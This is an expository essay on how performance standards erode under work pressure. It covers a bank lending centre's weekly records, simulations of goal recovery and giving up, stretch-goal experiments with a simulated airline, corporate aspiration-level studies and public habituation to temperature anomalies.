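Senge and Oliva thought that this might explain a trend across the insurance industry. Over about 50 years, insurers' expenses had fallen relative to premiums, while the cost of settlements and litigation had risen. Insurers tended to blame the rise on lawyers, juries and new risks such as toxic waste. Senge and Oliva suggested that the savings had caused part of it, because overstretched adjusters investigate and negotiate less well and the insurer then pays out more. Their model reproduced only the general shape of the two trends, and lawyers and juries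 could have produced the same shape. Testing the idea properly required an organisation with detailed records of its orders, staff and working hours.

### The lending centre

In 1990 the bank began to move back-office work out of its branches and into processing centres. The centre in the study handled personal loans, credit cards and small business accounts for 20 branches in London's West End. Work arrived by telephone, post and daily computer lists of problem accounts, such as those with overdrafts or missed payments. Most of this work ended in a letter or a call to the customer. The weekly records run from June 1994 to May 1995.

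The bank expected staff to deal with every item within 24 hours, so they could not let work pile up in busy weeks. They could not prepare in quiet weeks either, since nobody can answer a question before a customer asks it. *Tradeoffs in Responses to Work Pressure in the Service Industry* (Oliva, 2001), a companion article on the same centre, lists the options that remain once the work has arrived. Staff can work harder or longer, they can spend less time on each order, or management can add capacity.

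Adding capacity was slow. Managers took an average of four months to adjust their estimate of how many people they needed, to avoid hiring for a temporary peak. Once they had authorised a post, filling it took another seven months on average, and a new recruit was at first only 35 per cent as productive as an experienced colleague. The existing staff therefore had to absorb any extra work for most of a year.

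They did so mainly by cutting corners. Oliva estimated that when work pressure rose by 5 per cent, staff worked 1.8 per cent harder and spent 3.2 per cent less time on each order. Staff said in interviews and surveys that they cared deeply about customer service, but 14 of the 15 loan officers he interviewed admitted that under pressure they put less effort into documenting transactions and selling additional products. These admissions show that performance fell, but they don't show that the standard fell with it.

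### Inferring a standard from the time spent

In the model, the time staff spend on an order is the standard multiplied by an effect of work pressure. The effect is 1 when capacity matches the work to be done, and below 1 when there is too much work. For example, officers might spend an average of 30 minutes on an order in June and 28.5 minutes the following spring, with a normal workload both times (the minutes are invented). Work pressure can't explain the difference, so in the model the standard must have fallen.

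The two are harder to separate in practice, because the pressure depends on the standard. Staff who think an order deserves 28.5 minutes see less work ahead of them than staff who think it deserves 30. But the records of orders and staffing gave Oliva and Sterman a good deal of independent information about the workload.

The standard follows the floating-goal equation, with the time spent on an order as performance and separate adjustment times for falling (τ_down) and rising (τ_up). The estimate of τ_down is 18.8 weeks (95 per cent confidence interval 13.3 to 29.0 weeks). The records show no sign of upward adjustment, which corresponds to an infinite τ_up.

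If officers cut their time per order by 5 per cent and kept it there for three months, the standard would fall by about half as much, or 2.5 per cent (confidence interval 1.8 to 3.1 per cent). In a quiet month afterwards, officers might spend longer on each order, but the standard would not rise.

The standard therefore adjusts downward but not upward. Senge and Oliva assumed something similar in their 1993 model, where good service would not raise the standard unless management pressed for it. The bank's records are consistent with that assumption but may not test it severely, because only weeks in which staff spent more time than the standard can show whether it rises. If such weeks were rare, or the extra time was small, a standard that rose slowly would look the same as one that never rose.

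Over the year covered by the records, Oliva's simulation has the standard falling by 4 per cent.

### When lower standards look like productivity

Even four per cent of the time spent on an order matters, because managers also used the time per order to decide how many people the centre needed.

Suppose a centre receives 1,000 orders a week and staff think each deserves half an hour, so the centre needs 500 hours of work. During a busy spell the staff get used to spending 28.5 minutes on each order, and they keep that pace afterwards. Managers see 1,000 orders still finished within 24 hours, but in only 475 hours of work. They have no figures on customer satisfaction that they trust, so they conclude that the staff have become more efficient and authorise only enough people for 475 hours. As employees leave, the centre doesn't replace all of them. The next busy week puts the remaining staff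 under pressure sooner than before, and they cut their time again, starting from 28.5 minutes.

Oliva calls the first part of this sequence "false learning", because managers believe they have learned that the work takes less time. Lowering the standard relieves the pressure, since the centre then needs less capacity. He calls the second part a "death spiral", in which the lower estimate of required capacity leads, after a delay, to fewer staff, and the pressure returns.

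The managers had some reason to believe in higher productivity, because centralisation had made the lending officers more productive and improved the quality of the bank's loans as measured by a risk index. But a real gain in efficiency and a lower standard both show up as the same number of orders in fewer hours. To tell them apart, managers would have needed to know what customers were getting for the time. Some of the officers had heard about this directly. One reported that customers felt they had become a number, and another said it was hard to sell to people with whom the bank no longer had a relationship.

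Sales offered a more objective check. Oliva's regressions associate the year's fall in the standard with a 50 per cent drop in expected sales, which is startlingly large for a 4 per cent cut in time. The figure may be partly right, because selling was one of the first things officers dropped when rushed, so the few minutes they saved could have included most of it. But two things that decline over the same year will be correlated even if neither causes the other, and a regression on one year of data can do little to separate them. It is safer to conclude that the lost time had some commercial value than to rely on the 50 per cent figure.

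### What a rise in demand did to the simulated centre

To see how the responses interact, the researchers removed the random fluctuations from the model and started it in balance, with nobody working overtime and customers getting the expected service. In week 10 they raised the number of orders by 10 per cent and kept it there.

By week 15 no new capacity had arrived. Overtime was adding about 3 per cent to output, and a temporary cut in time per order about 5 per cent. The remaining 2 per cent came from a standard that had already begun to fall. Over the following months new staff replaced the overtime and the temporary cut in time per order, but the standard did not recover. In the end it was 5.4 per cent lower than at the start, and capacity was 4.1 per cent higher.

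Together, these two changes are just enough to handle the extra work, since 1.041 divided by 0.946 is 1.10. The simulated centre again completes every order on time without overtime. Its output per unit of capacity has risen by almost 6 per cent, so a manager looking at the production figures would see no reason to hire more people. By the time recruits are ready, the centre no longer appears to need as many.

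By a rough calculation, the standard absorbed more than half of the increase because it fell faster than staff could be added. Authorising and hiring staff took about 11 months, or 48 weeks, while the standard fell with a time constant of 18.8 weeks. Officers relieved only 64 per cent of the pressure by cutting their time per order and covered the rest by working harder, which lengthened the standard's effective time constant to about 29 weeks. With these figures, the formula for a single setback puts the standard's share of the adjustment at 62 per cent. In the simulation it was about 57 per cent.

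### Fluctuation, growth and the missing upward adjustment

A single permanent rise in demand is a simplification, because orders at a real lending centre go up and down and employees fall ill. Oliva and Sterman therefore ran the model 500 times with random variation. With the adjustment times they had estimated, the standard fell by an average of 3.1 per cent a year.

They then changed the upward adjustment time. When the standard rose only 10 per cent more slowly than it fell, the erosion shrank to 0.5 per cent a year. When it rose as quickly as it fell, the erosion was 0.3 per cent a year, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Over ten years, a loss of 3.1 per cent a year would lower the standard by 27 per cent, while a loss of 0.5 per cent a year would lower it by only 5 per cent. Most of the predicted erosion therefore depends on the estimate that the standard almost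 never adjusts upward, which is the estimate the records support least securely.

The lack of upward adjustment also explains why service in Oliva's longer simulations went on eroding well after capacity had caught up with demand. A centre with enough staff on average still has busy weeks, and each of them can lower the standard a little, while quiet weeks never raise it.

Growth erodes the standard even without a ratchet. With equal adjustment times and 3 per cent growth in demand, the simulated standard fell by 1.7 per cent a year. In a growing business, managers who add capacity only after demand has risen are always somewhat short of staff, so work pressure seldom goes away. This result is probably more general than the 3.1 per cent, because it needs only slow hiring and a standard that follows performance, both of which are better supported by the bank's records.

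### Policies that might have stopped the erosion

Oliva and Sterman also used the model to test remedies. These tests used a milder base case, in which the standard fell by 1.28 per cent a year, so their results can be compared with one another but not with the 3.1 per cent figure.

| Policy | Change in the standard per year |
|---|---|
| None (base case) | −1.28% |
| Faster hiring | −1.07% |
| Quality pressure on staff | −1.05% |
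| Half weight on an external norm | −0.77% |
| The same, with the norm 5% above full customer satisfaction | +0.86% |
| Combined policy | +1.39% |

Faster hiring removed only about a sixth of the erosion. Oliva judged that the bank could at best halve its 11 months of delay, because of the centre's relations with the district personnel office. Training recruits faster would have helped even less, because only 6 per cent of the staff were inexperienced at any time.

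Quality pressure, which pushes staff to give customers more time when service falls short, did little better. It starts only once there is a shortfall, and by then the standard has begun to follow performance down. The pressure reduces the shortfall, but the standard would rise only if staff exceeded it, and the pressure does not lead them to do that.

An external norm set at the level that fully satisfies customers has a similar weakness. If the norm and performance have equal weight, the standard moves toward the midpoint between them, which is below the norm because busy weeks keep performance below it. If the norm is set 5 per cent higher, the midpoint is above the level of full satisfaction whenever performance is less than 5 per cent below that level. This agrees with Oliva's finding that the standard recovered only when managers pressed staff to work above it. The annual rates don't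 show where the standard would settle, but even the lower norm should stop the fall at some point.

The combined policy has a drawback that the table doesn't show. Staff would do a larger share of any extra work through overtime, and long periods of hard work tire people and make them less productive. All of these results come from simulations rather than a trial, so they only predict what the bank might have gained.

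### How far the evidence goes

The study covers one centre for one year, about 50 weekly observations, while the centre was still starting up. Oliva restarted the model in equilibrium and the standard still eroded, which rules out the initial imbalance as the cause. But that run still used adjustment times from the start-up data.

The centre was new, so its staff may have been finding quicker ways to do the same work. Time per order would then fall without anyone accepting worse service, and the improvement would appear as erosion in a model that measures the standard in minutes. The fall would also look like a ratchet, since people rarely go back to a slower method in a quiet week. The officers' admissions and the lost sales suggest that at least some of the missing time had been useful to customers, but they don't show how much of the 4 per cent it was.

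Oliva and Sterman also set several parameters by judgement, and their figures are not always consistent. The time new staff take to become fully productive is 12 weeks in their paper but 12 months in Oliva's article. This probably matters little, because so few staff were inexperienced. More importantly, they checked the model against the same year of records they had used to build it, and predicting a second year would have been a harder test.

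*Cutting Corners and Working Overtime* suggests that whole industries may be locked into the same decline, but the national figures it cites are weak support. The published abstract puts the American Customer Satisfaction Index for services at 69.4 per cent in 2000, five points below 1994. An earlier version on the authors' page puts it at 67.7 in 1997. If the two figures are comparable, satisfaction rose over those three years.

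### Other services and later work

Oliva expected erosion to be strongest where staff tailor the service to each customer, work limited hours and need long training, as in insurance claims processing. A fast-food restaurant has a standardised product and can train people quickly, so he expected its staff to work harder before cutting the time per order. In health care, he expected professional standards and sympathy for patients to make staff work harder first and cut time only if the pressure lasted. He based these predictions on the structure of each service and did not estimate a standard for any of them.

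Later studies have tested parts of the theory. Rashwan and Arisha (2015), in *Modeling Behavior of Nurses in Clinical Medical Unit in University Hospital*, used interviews and a focus group at a large Irish hospital to check the two staff responses. The nurses said that they worked harder under pressure and that this quickly wore them out. They often couldn't cut treatment time for acutely ill patients, but they could save time on paperwork, much as the lending officers had. The study focuses mainly on burnout and doesn't estimate how fast a standard erodes.

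Ghayoor and Rahmani (2025), in *Improving Healthcare Service Quality*, model a hospital clinic where a visit is supposed to last 18 minutes and doctors under pressure cut it short. They describe a "death spiral", but the standard in their model stays fixed at 18 minutes. When the simulated clinic hires more experienced doctors and keeps them longer, visits return to about 17.5 minutes. If the doctors had come to regard shorter visits as normal, the same hiring would presumably have restored less of the lost time. Ghayoor and Rahmani validated the model with expert opinion and sensitivity tests, neither of which can show whether the doctors' standard had moved.

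The nearest recent work on AI is *Queue & AI* (2026), a queueing model of delays and rework in offices where AI drafts work cheaply and scarce human reviewers check it. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate a floating standard. It calls for task-level records of reviewers' effort, errors and rework, which could help distinguish faster checking from less careful checking.

No later study appears to have estimated the standard's upward and downward adjustment times at another organisation. Oliva and Sterman's model and the bank's historical data are available for download, so other researchers could test how strongly the data rule out a slow upward adjustment. A new study could measure the standard directly by asking staff every month how long an order should take and comparing their answers with the time they spend.

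## When does an eroded goal recover, and when do people give up?

The lending centre's records show no recovery, so we can't learn from them what one would take. Barlas and Yasarcan studied the question by simulation. In their model, an eroded goal recovers if people still give some weight to the official target, which they do only while they think they can reach it in time. They chose numbers that seemed reasonable and did not fit them to any organisation. The simulations therefore show what follows from the model's assumptions, but a threshold between, say, 400 and 450 points means nothing outside the model.

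### Stated and implicit goals

The stated goal is the one management announces, and the implicit goal is the unannounced one that people actually work toward. A company might tell its staff to raise customer satisfaction from 60 to 80 per cent within a year, while the staff, who have seen 60 per cent for as long as they can remember, privately aim for 65.

In the model, the implicit goal moves toward a mixture of the stated goal and traditional performance, which is the average performance people remember. The stated goal serves as the external standard E, and its weight w measures how much people believe in it. As in the run described earlier, performance starts at 100 out of a possible 1,000, and people at first accept the stated goal.

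If the weight is zero, the implicit goal falls to the remembered average and stays there. Once people aim for the performance they remember and achieve it, nothing in the model changes their goal or their performance, and the programme ends far below its target.

With a weight of 0.5 on the stated goal, performance recovers completely, but only after the implicit goal has fallen steeply. Suppose performance and the remembered average have both settled at 300 while the stated goal is still 1,000. People aim for 650, so performance rises and the remembered average follows. When both reach 600, people aim for 800. Even a weight of 0.1 would eventually bring full recovery, since people at 300 would aim for 370.

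Barlas and Yasarcan regard this as a weakness of the model, because it implies that any organisation that believes in its target even slightly will eventually reach it. Real people sometimes conclude that a target is out of reach and stop trying.

### Running out of time

They therefore gave the programme a deadline of 200 days and let the weight depend on motivation. People in this version estimate how many days they would need to close the gap to the stated goal at 5 points a day. That rate is the most they can gain in a day (15 points) minus the most they can lose (10). They are fully motivated if they need no more than 70 per cent of the remaining time, and have no motivation left if they need about twice the remaining time.

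Falling motivation reduces the weight on the stated goal, so people aim lower, and it also reduces how much they can improve in a day. At half motivation they can gain at most 7.5 points, which is less than the 10 that a high-performing organisation can lose, so performance drops whatever they are aiming for. The gap then widens as fewer days remain, and motivation falls further.

In the fullest version of the model, people also judge their progress over a 12-day horizon. If the goal looks too far away to reach in roughly that time, they give it less weight, even if the deadline is much later. The table lists the runs with a fixed stated goal. Its third column is calculated from the model's 5 points a day.

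| What people judge by | Stated goal | Days needed at 5 points a day | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline only | 1,000 | 180 | Recovery, then giving up |
| Deadline only | 750 | 130 | Goal reached |
| Deadline and 12-day horizon | 600 | 100 | Stagnation, then giving up |
| Deadline and 12-day horizon | 450 | 70 | Recovery, then giving up |
| Deadline and 12-day horizon | 400 | 60 | Goal reached |

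All of these goals were achievable in the model. A goal of 600 needed 100 days of full effort, and people had 200. But 100 days of work looks hopeless to someone who judges by the next 12, so people lost motivation and progressed as slowly as they had feared. Impatience seems to do more harm here than the deadline, since people who considered only the deadline reached a goal of 750, while those who also judged by the 12-day horizon failed at 450.

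In the run with a goal of 450, the implicit goal eroded at first, then climbed from about day 50 to day 175. Anyone who checked on day 150 would have reported a recovery, but that would have been misleading because time later ran short. A gap of 100 points takes 20 days to close, so it is no cause for worry with 100 days left but is discouraging with only 12.

Most standards have no deadline. A restaurant kitchen has to be clean next year as well, so its staff can't run out of time to meet the standard. They can still lose heart because the standard looks no closer than it did two weeks ago. For a lasting standard, the short horizon is therefore the more relevant part of the model.

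### Whose past is worth remembering?

A long memory helps preserve a standard when performance falls from a high level, but it deepened the erosion in Barlas and Yasarcan's programme, where performance started low. The formula for a single setback shows both effects. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one hospital normally sees 80 per cent of its emergency patients within an hour, until a brief strike cuts the figure to 40. Another normally manages 40 per cent, until temporary staff raise it to 80 for a few weeks. Afterwards, each hospital's staff work toward their remembered average, with a correction time of six months, and ease off if they are ahead of it. With a memory of six months, both hospitals end at 60 per cent. With a memory of 18 months, the hospital that had the strike recovers to 70, and the one that had temporary staff falls to 50.

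With the longer memory, each hospital returns closer to its past level. Slow adjustment therefore protects a standard only if people remember something better than the present.

When an organisation has a new target, the goal erodes more if people are slow to forget their old results, but it should erode less if they are slow to abandon the new target. In the model, the implicit goal follows the mixture of memory and stated goal with a delay of 10 days. The implicit goal starts at the stated level, so a longer delay would keep it high for longer while performance climbed.

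### Lowering a goal in order to raise it

A manager in the simulated organisation would do better to announce a goal of 400 than 450, but can't know that. Forrester warned in 1975 that people who set a goal can't tell whether it is possible, or so low that the system could do far better. Barlas and Yasarcan quote this warning, and their answer is to let the stated goal change according to a rule that requires only the performance record.

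Managers who follow the rule measure how fast performance has been rising, project that rate over the next 90 days, or over the time left if that is shorter, and announce the result as the goal. If performance is at 300 and has been rising by 1.5 points a day, the goal is 435. If it has stalled there, they assume a minimum gain of half a point a day and announce 345. The goal can never exceed the ideal of 1,000.

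Barlas and Yasarcan tested the rule with an initial stated goal of 900, far too high for a 200-day programme. Managers soon cut the goal, motivation recovered, and they raised the goal again as performance improved. Performance reached about 500 by the deadline, compared with 400 under the best of the fixed goals in the same model. With 350 days it reached 750, and with 500 days it reached 1,000. In all three runs, though, performance rose by about 2 points a day, well under the 5 that the model treats as possible.

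The rule contradicts Meadows's advice to keep standards absolute. She too is concerned with belief, because she thinks a decline is hard to stop once nobody believes the earlier level of performance is still possible. But she thinks an unmet goal reminds people of what is possible, whereas in Barlas and Yasarcan's model it convinces them that they will fail.

Each may be right about a different kind of goal. The Systems Thinker's *Using "Drifting Goals" to Keep Your Eye on the Vision* describes how the American food company Ore-Ida let its Tater Tots, a potato snack, deteriorate over a decade of cost-cutting. Factories ran their lines faster and changed how they stored and cooked the potatoes, and managers blamed falling sales on changing tastes. Nobody noticed the drop in quality because each year's product resembled the previous year's. Ore-Ida had once made the better product, so it had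 already shown that it could meet the old standard. Barlas and Yasarcan's organisation, by contrast, starts at 100 and has never been near 1,000. The Systems Thinker recommends holding on to the vision but warns that an unrealistic time frame can undermine even a good improvement programme.

Bagodi and Mahanty (*Drifting the goals archetype*, 2021) agree with Meadows. They combined a case from the Indian two-wheeler industry with a system dynamics model and found that managers who took corrective action did better in the long run than managers who lowered the goal. They advise never lowering the long-term goal. This doesn't quite contradict Barlas and Yasarcan, because the managers in Bagodi and Mahanty's case lowered the goal instead of taking corrective action, while the adaptive rule lowers it to get corrective action started. A manager could keep a long-term goal of 1,000 and set 345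 as the target for the next three months.

But the adaptive rule has a weakness that could not show up in the published runs, because performance started near the bottom of the scale and had little room to fall. Suppose performance starts at 800 and some pressure wears it down. Under the rule, managers then announce a goal 45 points above current performance. By the earlier equations, that gap holds performance steady only if the pressure people have failed to allow for, multiplied by the correction time, is no more than 45. Under heavier pressure, performance and the stated goal fall together. The official goal is then a floating goal, even though managers can say at every stage that it is more ambitious than their results.

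The rule also relies on people following the goal back up after it has come down. The simulated staff do this readily, but Oliva and Sterman found no sign that the standard ever rose at the lending centre, so a temporary target may become permanent.

### An airline with an ambitious board

Meadows's view implies that people who face a very high fixed goal will keep striving for it, while Barlas and Yasarcan's implies that many will abandon it. In two laboratory experiments reported in *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance* (2017), Gary, Yang and colleagues gave people stretch goals, which are targets so ambitious that few are likely to reach them.

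Participants managed a simulated start-up airline modelled on a real one, People Express. Every quarter they ordered aircraft, hired staff, and set fares, marketing spending and the range of services. They played three games of ten simulated years each, and the main analysis used only the third. The researchers randomly gave participants either a stretch goal or a moderate goal for total profit. The moderate goal was the median result from pilot tests in which players were told simply to do their best, and the stretch goal was the 90th percentile.

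In the first experiment, 134 managers from an executive MBA course played in 50 teams. The analysis covered 39 teams and excluded 11, ten of which ran out of time for the third game. In the second, 59 university students played alone and earned money for each profit goal they met. Nineteen per cent of the teams that had the stretch goal reached it, as did 13 per cent of the students.

About 10 per cent of the pilot players had reached the same level without any goal, so the goal may have helped very few people reach it. The numbers are too small to be sure, since four of the 30 students with a stretch goal (13 per cent) reached it.

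Gary and colleagues write that many participants abandoned the stretch goal for a lower one of their own, but they don't say how many. The press release from the publisher, INFORMS, *New study shows setting stretch goals in organizations undermines organizational performance*, mentions about 80 per cent, but that is the share who failed to reach the goal, which could include people who kept trying.

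The students' questionnaires are better evidence. Before the first game, students with stretch goals and students with moderate goals were about equally committed to them, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the third game, commitment had dropped to 4.0 among students with stretch goals and was 6.1 among those with moderate goals. The further students had fallen short in the second game, the less committed they were before the third.

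Gary and colleagues also estimated that the students were privately aiming for profits 47 per cent below the assigned goal in the stretch group and 18 per cent below it in the moderate group. But they calculated these figures with Forrester's weighted average, using each student's commitment as the weight on the assigned goal. This calculation assumes that less committed students aim closer to their past results, so it can't be evidence that they do. Asking the students what profit they were aiming for would have shown whether they do. In UNSW BusinessThink's *Why setting stretch goals is a double-edged sword*, Gary does say that some participants set themselves lower goals once they saw that they could not meet the assigned ones.

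As in the simulated programme with a goal of 600, people lost faith in an achievable goal. An earlier conference version of the paper, *Stretch Goals & Distribution of Performance*, reports that a set of simple decision rules beat the students' stretch goal by 5 per cent. One rule was to replace employees who left and hire a fixed number more for each new aircraft. The students didn't know these rules, and after two failures they had some reason to doubt they would find them.

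The effect on performance is less clear than the effect on commitment. These are the students' results in the third game:

| | Stretch goal | Moderate goal |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned profit goal | $820 million | $144 million |
| Reached the goal | 13% | 41% |
| Fell short but stayed solvent | 64% | 42% |
| Went bankrupt | 23% | 17% |
| Median profit | $185 million | $138 million |
| Standard deviation of profit | $527 million | $114 million |

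The difference in median profit is not statistically significant. Among the managers, the median team made $6 million with a stretch goal and more than $110 million with a moderate goal, but that difference isn't significant either. According to the conference version, more students reached the moderate profit level with stretch goals than with moderate goals. A goal that people only half believe in may still lead them to do better, as a weight between zero and one would imply.

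The students with stretch goals kept trying. They built larger airlines than the other students, with a median of nine aircraft against four. They said they were willing to take more risk, and they more often changed a decision by over 30 per cent from one quarter to the next. In Barlas and Yasarcan's model, people who fall behind either keep improving or lose heart. Many of these students seem instead to have gambled, a response the model does not include. The gambling probably explains much of the wide spread in profits, with a few very large successes and many poor results.

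Two games were enough to weaken people's commitment to a goal that never changed, which suggests that management can't preserve a goal in people's minds just by refusing to change it. The experiment gives much less support to the claim that people perform worse as a result, at least for the typical participant.

Gary and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the adaptive rule, because every assigned goal stayed fixed. They think lowering an impossible goal might restore commitment, or might start the erosion that Meadows fears. To find out, researchers could add a third group to the same game, cut its target after a bad start, raise it as profits recovered, and ask the players each year what profit they were really aiming for.

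## How quickly do people's standards adjust?

The lending centre's standard fell with a time constant of 18.8 weeks. Elsewhere, researchers have found adjustment times ranging from a few months, for companies' sales targets, to several years, for what Americans regard as ordinary weather. Some of these figures describe beliefs about what will happen rather than standards for what should happen. A person who has lived through three years of 8 per cent inflation may predict 8 per cent for next year and still think that 2 per cent would be right. Changing the prediction is learning, and the standard erodes only if the person revises the 2 per cent. Company targets fall in between, because managers base them partly on what they think the company can do and partly on what they want from it.

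### From a weight to a time constant

Studies outside system dynamics usually report a weight instead of a time constant. Suppose people revise a goal once in every period of length Δ, and each time close a fraction α of its distance to the latest result. A fraction 1 − α of the distance then remains. In a continuous model with time constant τ, the fraction that remains after the same period is e^(−Δ/τ). The two agree if

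τ = −Δ/ln(1 − α).

The commuter whose idea of a normal journey moved a fifth of the way each week therefore had a time constant of about 4.5 weeks. Conversely, the bank's time constant of 18.8 weeks means that the standard closed about 5 per cent of the gap to performance each week. Dividing the period by the weight gives a fair approximation of the time constant only when the weight is small. For a weight of 0.8 a year, it gives fifteen months, but the actual time constant is seven and a half.

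Management researchers call a goal an "aspiration level", and most of them start from a rule that Richard Cyert and James March published in 1963. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, restate it as a weighted average of last period's goal, last period's performance, and the last performance of comparable organisations. With C for that comparison, the rule is

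Gₜ = a₁Gₜ₋₁ + a₂Sₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁,

where the three weights add up to one. This is the floating goal with an external standard, written in steps. The fraction α that the goal moves in each period is 1 − a₁, and the weight w on the external standard is a₃/(a₂ + a₃). In 1981 Daniel Levinthal and March simulated firms searching for better technology and used the version without the comparison, which is plain exponential smoothing of a firm's own results.

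### Sales targets

Few researchers have been able to observe companies' goals directly. Most calculate a goal from past results, which assumes that goals follow past results rather than testing whether they do. Luo and Shinkle found a better source in the proxy statements of American public companies, which disclose the results that top executives must achieve to earn their bonuses. They collected yearly sales targets for 388 companies from 2006 to 2016, a total of 2,109 observations.

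On average, last year's target had a weight of 0.051 in the new target, and last year's actual sales had a weight of 0.844. The median sales of the industry had a weight of 0.008, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. These weights don't add up to one, so there are two ways to get α from them. If it is one minus the weight on the old target, α is 0.949 and

τ = −12/ln(0.051) ≈ 4 months.

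If 0.844 is the weight on actual sales, then α is 0.844 and the time constant is about six and a half months. Companies don't revise these targets continuously, so in practice each yearly revision would close most of the gap between the old target and actual sales.

The estimate is less secure than its small standard errors suggest. Old targets and actual sales are correlated at 0.98, so it is hard to tell from the data which of them a new target follows. The regression also compares each company with itself over five or six years on average, and with such short records this method tends to underestimate the weight on the old target. If the true weight were 0.3, the time constant would be ten months.

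The speed of adjustment also varies by industry, and companies rely more on the old target where sales fluctuate less. By a calculation from Luo and Shinkle's coefficients, companies in an industry one standard deviation steadier than average put a weight of about 0.38 on the old target, which gives a time constant of about a year. In an industry one standard deviation more volatile than average, the weight is negative, so the formula can't give a time constant. When Luo and Shinkle repeated the analysis for return on assets and earnings per share, some of these patterns reversed. Any single figure for how fast companies adjust their goals is therefore an average over different cases.

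A sales target that closely follows sales isn't necessarily an eroding standard. Sales at most large companies grow in most years, so these targets probably followed performance up more often than down. Boards also use these targets to set pay, and a target set without regard to last year's sales would be a poor basis for a bonus.

### Teams, branches and negative weights

*Aspiration Level Adaptation* (Lant, 1992) studied goals under more controlled conditions. Groups of people acted as the top management teams of simulated companies and repeatedly set goals as their results came in. Lant used their choices to compare several models of how people set goals. In the "attainment discrepancy" model, people start from their previous goal and adjust it by a fraction of the amount by which they missed or exceeded it. Models derived from theories of expectations treat a goal more like a forecast.

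The attainment discrepancy model did well, and *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization* (Mezias, Chen and Murphy, 2002) found the same pattern in field data. Goals were higher where the previous goal had been higher and where performance had exceeded it. A unit that did better than similar units tended to have a lower goal than its own record would predict. Mezias and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that managers try to reduce differences among similar units.

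These results support the floating goal as a description of what organisations do, but we can't infer how fast goals adjust from the signs of the effects. Lant's periods are also rounds of a game, so a weight estimated from them gives a speed per decision, with no obvious way to convert a simulated year into real months.

Sinha, Bromiley and Joseph, in *Aspiration Adaptation*, describe the previous goal as the strongest influence in the financial services study, which used planning data from the branches of a large bank. It would be easy to conclude that the branches' goals moved slowly. But the attainment discrepancy model has the form

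Gₜ = b₁Gₜ₋₁ + b₂(Sₜ₋₁ − Gₜ₋₁),

and the previous goal appears in it twice. Its total weight is b₁ − b₂. If b₁ were 1 and b₂ were 0.6 (invented values), the previous goal would have the larger coefficient, yet the goal would close 60 per cent of the gap in every period. Anyone comparing speeds across this literature has to put the equations into the same form first.

Sinha and colleagues tested the Cyert and March rule on first-year MBA students, who ran a simulated battery manufacturer in teams of three to five. Each simulated year, the team set a target for unit sales. The analysis covered 336 plays of the game and 1,457 simulated years. Past sales had a weight of 1.31 on the new target, and the previous target had a weight of −0.21. If two teams had both sold 80 units, but one had aimed for 100 and the other for 90, the team that aimed for 100 would set its next target about 2 units lower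 than the other's. The weights on past sales, the previous target and the industry added up to 0.78 instead of one.

No time constant corresponds to a negative weight on the old goal. The teams overreacted, moving their targets more than smoothing toward performance would. The rules of the game probably explain this. A higher target let a team spend more on research, but a team that missed its target badly once, or slightly several times, went bankrupt. Sinha and colleagues suggest that managers who face severe punishment for missing a target will react against a high target that their results don't support. Goals could therefore fall faster than smoothing would predict in an organisation that punishes missing them.

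Motivation may matter for the same reason. In the research on personal goals at HKUST, people who pursued a goal for its own sake lowered it only a little after failing and raised it readily after succeeding. People who pursued a goal for an external reward lowered it easily and had little reason to raise it. The lending officers don't fit this pattern very well, since they said they cared deeply about customers and their standard still fell. Perhaps people's own motives have less influence on their standards when they are short of staff than when they are pursuing a private goal such as running five kilometres.

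The same research, which included four experiments, suggests that people adjust their goals less than proportionally after large misses. If so, a goal closes a smaller share of the gap in a given time after a large fall in performance than after a small one. A time constant estimated from ordinary fluctuations would then overstate how fast people lower their standards after a sudden, severe fall.

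### How much do other organisations' results count?

It would also be useful to know the external weight w, which determines how far a goal falls. Based on Luo and Shinkle's weights, w is about 0.01 for sales targets. But Sinha and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis by Henrich Greve in which industry performance had a weight of 0.8 and the firm's own history had a weight of 0.2.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain most of this. Greve inferred firms' goals by trying many combinations of weights and keeping the one that best explained what the firms did. Luo and Shinkle observed goals directly, but they compared each company with the industry's median sales, which is not a natural target for a company ten times that size. When they used the average of the top 25 per cent of firms instead, it did have a significant effect on targets. The effect disappeared when they used the top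 20 per cent, which makes it hard to put much faith in either result.

In the MBA game, the industry weight was 0.9 under Greve's formula, but the same data showed no significant industry effect under Cyert and March's. The game had no figures for individual competitors, so Sinha and colleagues multiplied each team's own sales by the growth of the market. The formula's outside comparison was therefore mostly the team's own past performance. None of these studies provides a value of w reliable enough to use in a forecast.

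In Greve's analysis, the part of the goal that came from a firm's own history kept 20 per cent of its old value each year and took the rest from the latest performance. This implies a time constant of about seven and a half months, close to the figure for bonus targets. Greve (2002) also points out that a historical goal adjusts quickly when managers concentrate on current performance and slowly when they concentrate on the longer record.

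### When strange weather stops being strange

Researchers have had to infer what the public regards as normal from what people say, because the public doesn't have a single set of accounts or a small group that decides on targets, as a company does. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, used the fact that people talk about weather when it is unusual. They collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and used a list of words to pick out the posts about weather.

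For each county and week of the year, Moore and colleagues used the average temperature from 1981 to 1990 as a fixed reference. The climate has since changed by different amounts in different places and seasons, so some counties had unusual temperatures in late March for many years in a row and others never did. The researchers could therefore test whether people in a county posted less about, say, a cold week if the same week had also been cold in earlier years. Their statistical model estimated a separate effect for each of the previous 15 years and controlled for rain, humidity, cloud and the number of Twitter users.

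In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3°C below the reference temperature at first led people to post more about weather. Where the same anomaly had recurred for more than five years, it no longer did. Only temperatures from two to eight years earlier reduced people's surprise, and those from two to four years earlier had the most effect. People seemed to get used to hot and humid weather even faster, but the data included fewer such weeks and those estimates are less precise.

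This pattern can be compared with exponential smoothing by average lag, even though exponential smoothing would give last year the largest weight. If the years from two to eight years ago all counted equally, the public's idea of normal weather would lag five years behind the actual weather. The more recent years in that range count more, so the lag must be somewhat shorter. In exponential smoothing, the average lag equals the time constant, so the comparable adjustment time is a little under five years.

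The climate changes little over a lag of that length. If a region warms by half a degree per decade, a baseline that is five years behind is only a quarter of a degree too cool. Moore and colleagues applied their estimated baseline to 40 simulations of a high-emissions future. Temperatures rose far above the historical average during the century, but 26 per cent of years were cooler than what people would have come to consider normal.

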